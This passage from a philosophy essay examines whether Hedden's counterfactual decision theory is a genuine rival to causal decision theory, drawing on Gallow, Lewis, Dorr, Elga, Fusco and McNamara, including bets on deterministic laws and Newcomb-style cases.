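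Gallow replies that the word "cause" covers two different relations. *Token causation* holds between particular events, as when a throw breaks a window. *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'* (Baumgartner and Glynn, 2013) describes an actual cause in this sense as an event that helped to bring about the effect, unlike a backup that could have done so but never came into play. *Causal influence* holds when your choice affects whether, when or how something happens. In Gallow's example, whether we catch the bus influences when we arrive.

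In the window case, your throw would be a token cause of the breakage, but you have no influence over whether the window breaks. Gallow thinks responsibility depends on token causation, while control depends on influence. If you throw, you are to blame for the broken window and ought to pay for it, even though you never had any control over whether the owner would need a new one. When you are deciding what to do, you need to know what you control.

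According to Gallow, the idea behind CDT was that you should ignore whatever you can't influence, which implies that you shouldn't throw. One sentence in Gallow's article attributes the other idea to causal decision theorists, but this is clearly a slip, since the rest of the argument requires the reverse. The evidence for Gallow's reading is fairly good. Lewis's paragraph begins with causing good results, but it ends by criticising EDT for seeking good news about matters "which you have no control over". Lewis also defined causal dependence so that one event depends on another only if the other would raise its chance, and your throw wouldn't raise the chance that the window breaks. Christopher Hitchcock had already argued in 2013 that the "cause" in causal decision theory is this kind of dependence and not token causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which notes that it follows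 Hitchcock, presents Hedden's point as one about the slogan that CDT favours options with good effects.

### Going for a walk because you like walking

Hedden's second argument concerns *constitution*, in which performing an action is itself the good result. Gallow gives the example of choosing between going for a walk and sitting at home, when you like walking for its own sake. If you counted only what your action would cause, you couldn't count the walk itself as a good result, because nothing causes itself. Counterfactual decision theory does count it, because it is trivially true that if you went for a walk, you would go for a walk.

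Schwarz had raised a similar problem for a variant of a theory that appears in some of Sobel's papers. The variant adds up the values of only those outcomes that an action would cause or that would obtain anyway. Schwarz's *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* describes Frank, who cares about speaking the truth for its own sake. Whether his words are true isn't a causal consequence of his saying them. According to Schwarz, the variant therefore wrongly implies that Frank's wish to be truthful has no bearing on what he should say. Sobel's own formula adds up the values of whole worlds instead, and Schwarz has a different objection to it. If the causal restriction excludes any worlds that would otherwise count, the weights add up to less than one, which moves an action's value towards zero for no good reason. If it excludes none, Sobel's theory is the same as the older counterfactual theory.

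Hedden directs the objection at Lewis. As Hedden describes Lewis's theory, a dependency hypothesis describes everything that doesn't depend causally on what you do. Your going for a walk doesn't depend causally on itself, so a dependency hypothesis could apparently include the fact that you go. But then "you stay at home and this hypothesis is true" would be a contradiction, so V(AK) would be undefined and Lewis's formula couldn't assign any value to staying at home.

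Gallow answers that this description conflates two others. Skyrms's dependency hypotheses describe the factors outside your influence, while Lewis's describe how the things you care about depend on what you do. Neither kind includes the choice itself, because how you choose is within your influence and isn't a fact about how anything depends on your choice. Lewis also insisted that every dependency hypothesis be compatible with every available action.

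Gallow then works out the example using Lewis's formula. Walking and having cake is worth 4, getting just one of them is worth 2, and getting neither is worth 0. The only relevant hypotheses are that there will be cake whatever you do and that there will be jello whatever you do, each with a probability of ½:

- U(walk) = ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3
- U(stay at home) = ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1

Lewis's formula correctly includes the value of the walk, because V(AK) is the value of the action and the hypothesis *together*. Hedden's formula gives the same values. Lewis's informal description was careless, and Gallow concedes that it seems to assume that you care only about things other than the act itself.

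### Whether the theory is a rival to CDT

Hedden first counts Joyce's theory among the standard versions of CDT, but later classifies it as a form of counterfactual decision theory. Hedden writes that "my only objection is terminological", meaning that Joyce shouldn't call himself a "causal" decision theorist. Hedden cites only Lewis's and Skyrms's theories as properly causal. Gallow points out that because Hedden accepts counterfactual determinacy, Hedden should also agree with Lewis's and Skyrms's recommendations, provided the outcomes meet the conditions under which their formulas and Hedden's agree.

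Hedden holds that Lewis defined dependency hypotheses in terms of causation, while Gallow holds that he defined them in terms of counterfactuals. Lewis's article has some support for both readings. Lewis introduced the hypotheses in causal terms and made the formula his main thesis. He put forward "much more tentatively" a subsidiary thesis, that the hypotheses are all made up of counterfactuals about chances. Gallow traces this caution to Lewis's misgivings about whether there are always definite chances. Lewis had a different reason for introducing the hypotheses in causal terms. He, Skyrms and Joyce wanted a theory that philosophers could accept whether they explained causal influence by counterfactuals, by chances or in some other way. In the abstract of *Causal decision theory* (1981), Lewis suggests that the different versions of the theory "have more in common than meets the eye".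 They could all share the name "causal", and Hedden's theory fits comfortably among the versions that use counterfactuals.

Hedden could reply that if counterfactuals are enough to guide choice, it is misleading to call the theory causal. The strength of this reply depends on whether we explain influence in terms of counterfactuals or the reverse. Lewis and Joyce explained influence in terms of counterfactuals, so their theories don't need a separate notion of causation, and Hedden's name for the theory is arguably more informative. Skyrms instead used influence to determine which counterfactuals count. This difference matters to philosophers who doubt that causation is a basic feature of the world. A well-known argument against them is that we need causation to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones, and this argument fails if counterfactuals are enough.

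Schwarz reports that Arif Ahmed, a critic of causal decision theory (CDT), denies that name to any theory based on a non-causal relation of counterfactual dependence, though many supporters of CDT don't share the view of causation behind this objection. Hedden does not seem to have answered Gallow in print. His publication list on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, included no reply as of June 2026.

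Gallow has the stronger argument about the window and the walk. These two cases refute a slogan that causal decision theorists should stop using, but Lewis, Joyce and Hedden all give the same advice in both. To show that counterfactual decision theory is a rival to causal decision theory, Hedden needs a case in which something that you have no causal influence over would be different if you chose differently. His third argument, about deterministic laws, is meant to provide one.

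## Choice in a deterministic world: bets on the laws and the past

Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the complete state of the world at any one time, together with the laws, fixes its state at every other time. If you kept your hand down a moment ago, the past and the laws together entail that you did. So if you had raised it, either the past would have been different or something would have happened that the actual laws rule out. But raising your hand can't cause a change in the early universe or in the laws of physics. Hedden takes this to be the third way in which causation and counterfactual dependence differ.

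### What would have been different

David Lewis thought that if you had raised your hand, the past would have been the same until shortly before you acted. Then a tiny event, perhaps a few neurons firing in a way the actual laws rule out, would have led you to raise it. Lewis called such an event a miracle, but it would break only our laws, not the slightly different laws of the imagined world.

Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that if things had gone differently in a deterministic world, the actual laws would still have held without exception. The past would have been different all the way back, though only in microscopic details, so the history books would read the same. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara quotes Dorr's example of Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water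 on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. That sounds absurd, but it also sounds odd to say, as Dorr's view implies, that if you had blinked just now, the universe would have been different billions of years ago.

Gallow rejects both claims when the counterfactuals are read causally. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz explains how Gallow tries to hold both the laws and the initial conditions fixed, but isn't convinced that the attempt succeeds.

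### Hedden's bet

Hedden asks you to choose between two bets on a proposition, Q, which says that the universe's initial state and laws together guarantee that you take Bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Bet B | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

If you take A, you were almost certainly determined to take it, so Q is true and you win $1. If you take B, Q is false and you lose $1. You can never collect the $10, so taking A seems the obvious choice.

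Hedden adapted the bet from Arif Ahmed, whose *Causal Decision Theory is false* uses the same payoffs. In Ahmed's version, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition written on a slip of paper in his pocket. Ahmed concludes that CDT recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

Hedden's argument that CDT gets the choice wrong has five steps:

1. You have no causal control over the initial state of the universe, or over the laws.
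2. So you have no causal control over whether Q is true, and CDT treats Q and its negation as dependency hypotheses, the possibilities it holds fixed when comparing your options.
3. B is $9 better than A if Q is true, and $9 better if Q is false.
4. CDT forbids an option if another is better under every dependency hypothesis, so it forbids A.
5. If you took A, Q would be true, and if you took B, Q would be false. Counterfactual decision theory therefore values A at 1 and B at −1, and recommends A.

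Hedden doesn't take sides between Lewis and Dorr, and argues that step 5 holds on either account. On Dorr's account, the initial state would have been one that, with the actual laws, led you to take A. On Lewis's account, the laws would have been slightly different, but Hedden thinks they would still have been deterministic, so they and the initial state would still have entailed that you took A.

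If a human bookmaker worked out whether Q was true by watching what you did, you would control the payout even if you had no control over Q. Gallow therefore imagines that an omniscient deity offers the bets and pays you in the afterlife.

### Gallow's replies

The inference from step 1 to step 2 assumes that if you control neither of two things, you don't control their combination. Gallow offers a counterexample from quantum physics. You can send a pair of photons towards a filter with either matching or opposite polarisations. Horizontally polarised photons have a 90% chance of getting through, and vertically polarised ones 10%. Either way, each photon has a 50% chance of getting through, so you have no control over whether either one does. But the chance that *both* get through is 41% if their polarisations match and 9% if they are opposite. Hedden could avoid this objection by directly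 assuming that you have no control over the combination of the laws and the initial state.

That would still not make Q a dependency hypothesis in Lewis's sense. Dependency hypotheses must be compatible with every available action, and you can't take B if the laws and the initial state entail that you take A. Gallow argues that Skyrms should accept the same requirement. If a hypothesis is outside your influence, it would still be true if you took B, so it must be possible for you to take B while it is true.

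The same incompatibility undermines step 3. B is better than A when Q is true only if the combination "you take B and Q is true" has a value. That combination is impossible, so the $10 in the table is irrelevant.

This reply works only because of how Hedden worded the bet. His Q concerns whatever the laws would be, while Ahmed's version concerns the *actual* laws. You could take B even if the initial state and the actual laws entailed that you would take A, provided the actual laws were breached. On Lewis's account, the initial state would be the same whatever you did, so your choice would not affect whether Ahmed's proposition was true. CDT then does recommend B, but so does Hedden's formula. If r is your probability that Ahmed's proposition is true, A is worth 11r − 10 and B is worth 11r − 1. On Dorr's account, the formula recommends A, as Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws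 (EDC, ch.5)*. So Hedden needs the revised wording to claim that the counterfactual theory recommends A whichever account is right.

Even with that wording, the claim depends on whether the laws would still be deterministic if one of Lewis's miracles occurred. For Lewis, the laws belong to the "best system", the description of the world that best balances simplicity and informativeness. Hedden suggests that the best system for a world with a small miracle would match ours except in one tiny region, where it would specify exactly what happens. The laws would then determine everything, including your choice of A.

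Gallow points out that Lewis allowed the best system to include particular facts, but added that "only the regularities of the system are to count as laws". A stipulation about one small region is a particular fact, so the laws would leave open what happened there and whether you took A. Q would then be false, and A would lose $10. This interpretation of Lewis is hard to fault. Hedden could adopt a broader account of laws, but would then need to defend it.

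If Gallow is right, what A would pay depends on what you are actually going to do. If you are going to take A, Q is already true and A would win $1. If you are going to take B, A would have lost you $10. Your confidence that A would win therefore equals your probability of taking it, P(A):

- U(A) = P(A) × 1 + (1 − P(A)) × (−10) = 11·P(A) − 10
- U(B) = −1

A is better than B only if your probability of taking A is above 9/11, or about 82%. If you are 90% sure that you will take A, then A is worth −0.1. If you are 50% sure, A is worth −4.5 and B is better. The decision is self-reinforcing, like choosing between cities when a benefactor has left a present in the one where she expected you to go.

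Lewis's formula gives these values too, provided that taking B when "A would win" is true has a nonzero probability. On Gallow's reasoning, that combination hardly ever occurs, and the formula would be undefined if its probability were zero. Lewis replied that a rational person never gives such a combination zero probability. Gallow describes a far-fetched world that could have the small remaining probability. It contains only trillions of duplicates of you, all facing this choice, and you alone take B. If you had taken A, "everyone who faces this choice takes A" would have had no exceptions, so it would have counted as a law and Q would have been true.

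Gallow urges caution about the intuition that it is always foolish to take B. If you are confident that you will take B and can't affect the payouts, you should also be confident that B pays $9 more than A would have. Whether or not the advice is foolish, it comes from Lewis's account of counterfactuals, so Hedden's formula gives it too.

On Dorr's account, Hedden's formula recommends A however likely you are to take it. Gallow thinks CDT would agree, because if the microscopic past would vary with your choice, you have some causal influence over it. Dorr, however, denies that these counterfactuals reveal causal influence. If ordinary counterfactuals work as Dorr says while causal ones work as Lewis says, Hedden's theory and CDT can disagree about the bet. Gallow grants that this would be a reason to prefer Hedden's theory to versions of CDT like Skyrms's, which stipulate that their counterfactuals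 hold fixed whatever you can't influence. To use this argument, Hedden would have to stop being neutral and side with Dorr.

### Elga's two cases

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, uses a pair of decisions to show a drawback of siding with Dorr. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws of nature. You think D is more likely true than not, and in both decisions you either raise your hand or keep it down.

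- In *Betting on the laws*, you endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. You care only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods.
- In *Newcomb on the past*, you care a great deal about whether a proposition H is true. H says that the world was in a state at the start of 1900 that, if D is true, guarantees that you raise your hand now. H's being true is worth M to you, and keeping your hand down is worth a smaller amount, T.

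It seems obvious that you should endorse D in the first case. The second case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million dollars and T in place of the thousand. You can't influence what happened in 1900, so if you favour two-boxing, you should apparently keep your hand down.

Elga proves that no "suppositional" theory can give both verdicts. Such a theory values an action by averaging the values of possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are on the supposition that you perform it. EDT, Lewis's theory and Joyce's all qualify, and so does Hedden's formula given counterfactual determinacy. The proof assumes that both cases are possible, that you bring the same probabilities to each, and that the theory uses the same method of supposition in each. It also assumes that the verdict in the second case holds for any positive M and T. The reasoning can be put as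 follows:

1. Suppose that you raise your hand. If D is true, H must be true as well, so H is at least as probable as D.
2. Suppose that you keep your hand down. If H is true, D must be false, so H is at most as probable as D's being false.
3. For endorsing D to be the better bet, D must be more probable on the supposition that you raise your hand than its falsity is on the supposition that you keep it down.
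4. It follows that H is more probable on the supposition that you raise your hand than on the supposition that you keep it down.
5. If M is large enough compared with T, raising your hand is then better in *Newcomb on the past*, so the theory one-boxes.

Suppose you are 90% sure of D and, following Dorr, hold it fixed. H is then at least 90% probable if you raise your hand and at most 10% probable if you don't. If M is 1,000,000 and T is 1,000, raising your hand is worth at least 900,000 and keeping it down is worth at most 101,000.

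Hedden's formula must therefore get one of the cases wrong by a two-boxer's standards. On Dorr's account, it recommends raising the hand because 1900 would then have been better. On Lewis's account, it has trouble with the bet on D. As McNamara shows in a similar case of Ahmed's, if you correctly endorsed D, you would also have been correct to deny it, because a law would then have been broken and D would have been false. Denying D is therefore at least as good as endorsing it, however strong the evidence for D. Hedden could be neutral about Q because Q combines the past and the laws in one proposition, whereas Elga's cases separate them.

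The result is just as awkward for CDT. Elga also shows that you can't hold both H and D fixed if you think D is more likely than not. If you held both fixed, steps 1 and 2 would imply that D is no more probable than H, and H no more probable than not-D, so D's probability could not exceed 50%. In this case, you therefore can't follow the advice to hold fixed everything you can't influence, which Gallow takes to be the core of CDT.

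Elga thinks one could reasonably give up any of the three commitments, but finds none of the choices comfortable. A follower of Dorr could accept one-boxing in *Newcomb on the past* because hardly anyone cares so much about the state of the world in 1900. A follower of Lewis could deny that you should always endorse D, because the laws depend counterfactually, though not causally, on what you do. Elga calls this second option giving up CDT "strictly so-called". That supports Hedden's view that causal and counterfactual decision theory are different theories, but in this case the counterfactual one gives the less attractive advice.

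### Changing your mind during deliberation

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) rejects the assumption that you use the same probabilities in both cases. You may start with the same probabilities, but the prizes differ, so you deliberate differently. By the time you act, you may be confident that you will raise your hand in one case and keep it down in the other.

Fusco illustrates this with a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the resident to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the resident to go. If the resident starts out 75% confident that the money is in Hoboken, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. Deliberation then makes the resident more confident of staying.

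In a separate problem, another predictor has put $20 in the resident's bank account if she expected the resident to stay, and there is $5 to collect in Secaucus. Going is worth $5 more than staying whatever the prediction was, so the resident decides, after deliberating, to take the bus. The resident starts with the same opinions in both problems but reaches different choices and final opinions. Fusco argues that CDT can likewise endorse D in one of Elga's cases and two-boxing in the other.

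If you faced both of Elga's decisions at once, your payoff would be the sum of the prizes. Unless T is worth more than winning the bet on D, neither option is better in every possible situation. In that case the combined decision is not a Newcomb problem, and defenders of CDT are not already committed to keeping your hand down.

But Fusco assumes that supposing an action never changes the probability of something you are sure it can't influence. By Elga's second proof, this can't hold for both D and H while you think D more likely than not. Letting your opinions differ between the problems doesn't remove this conflict, because it arises within each one. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues that a theory of deliberation can give advice without settling this.

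Fusco's preferred rule permits any option that would look at least as good as the others once you were sure of choosing it. In Hedden's bet, with Gallow's figures, the rule permits A even if you are initially less than 9/11 sure of choosing it. It also permits B, since A would be worth −10 to someone certain of taking B. Hedden could add the same rule to the counterfactual formula, so it gives neither theory an advantage.

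Joyce doubts that you face a real decision in such cases. If D is true, one of your apparent options is impossible for you, though you don't know which. According to Fusco, Joyce concludes that you can ignore the possibility that D is true, even if you are nearly certain of it. McNamara disagrees and holds that you can be certain of determinism and still see yourself as free to choose.

### Letting the context decide

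McNamara drops a different assumption of Elga's, that a theory must use the same method of supposition in every decision. McNamara argues that context affects what we hold fixed even on the non-backtracking reading. For example, it can be right to say that if Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we are discussing modern weapons or Caesar's own.

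According to McNamara, when you make a decision, you should hold fixed how the outcomes you care about depend causally on what you do, provided that this dependence is itself causally independent of your choice and compatible with every option. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, you hold fixed what is in the opaque box, so you take both boxes. In a bet on whether D is true, you hold D fixed and endorse it.

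Ahmed's bet on the past raises two competing questions, one about the past and one about the laws, and you can't hold both answers fixed. McNamara holds neither fixed and allows every way of ranking worlds by similarity. The probability of each counterfactual then equals the corresponding conditional probability, so the theory agrees with EDT and recommends the bet you expect to win. Gallow reports that McNamara's theory also favours A in Hedden's version. But McNamara has to explain why this bet differs from Newcomb's problem, since Elga thinks the usual argument for two-boxing applies equally well to both.

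*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) also keeps a counterfactual model of choice but restricts which counterfactuals are relevant. As Elga describes the proposal, you leave out combinations of actions and dependency hypotheses that are inconsistent with the laws. In Ahmed's bet, this would exclude taking A and losing, and taking B and winning.

McNamara agrees with Hedden that Lewis's and Skyrms's dependency hypotheses are too detailed for a deterministic world. Something that doesn't depend causally on your choice can still entail what you choose, and a theory that holds it fixed can't assign a value to the other options. But McNamara's remedy, which uses Hedden's preferred formula, relies on causal independence to decide which counterfactuals count, and McNamara calls the result causal decision theory. If Hedden adopted this remedy to get sensible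 advice about both the laws and the past, counterfactual decision theory would depend on causation after all.
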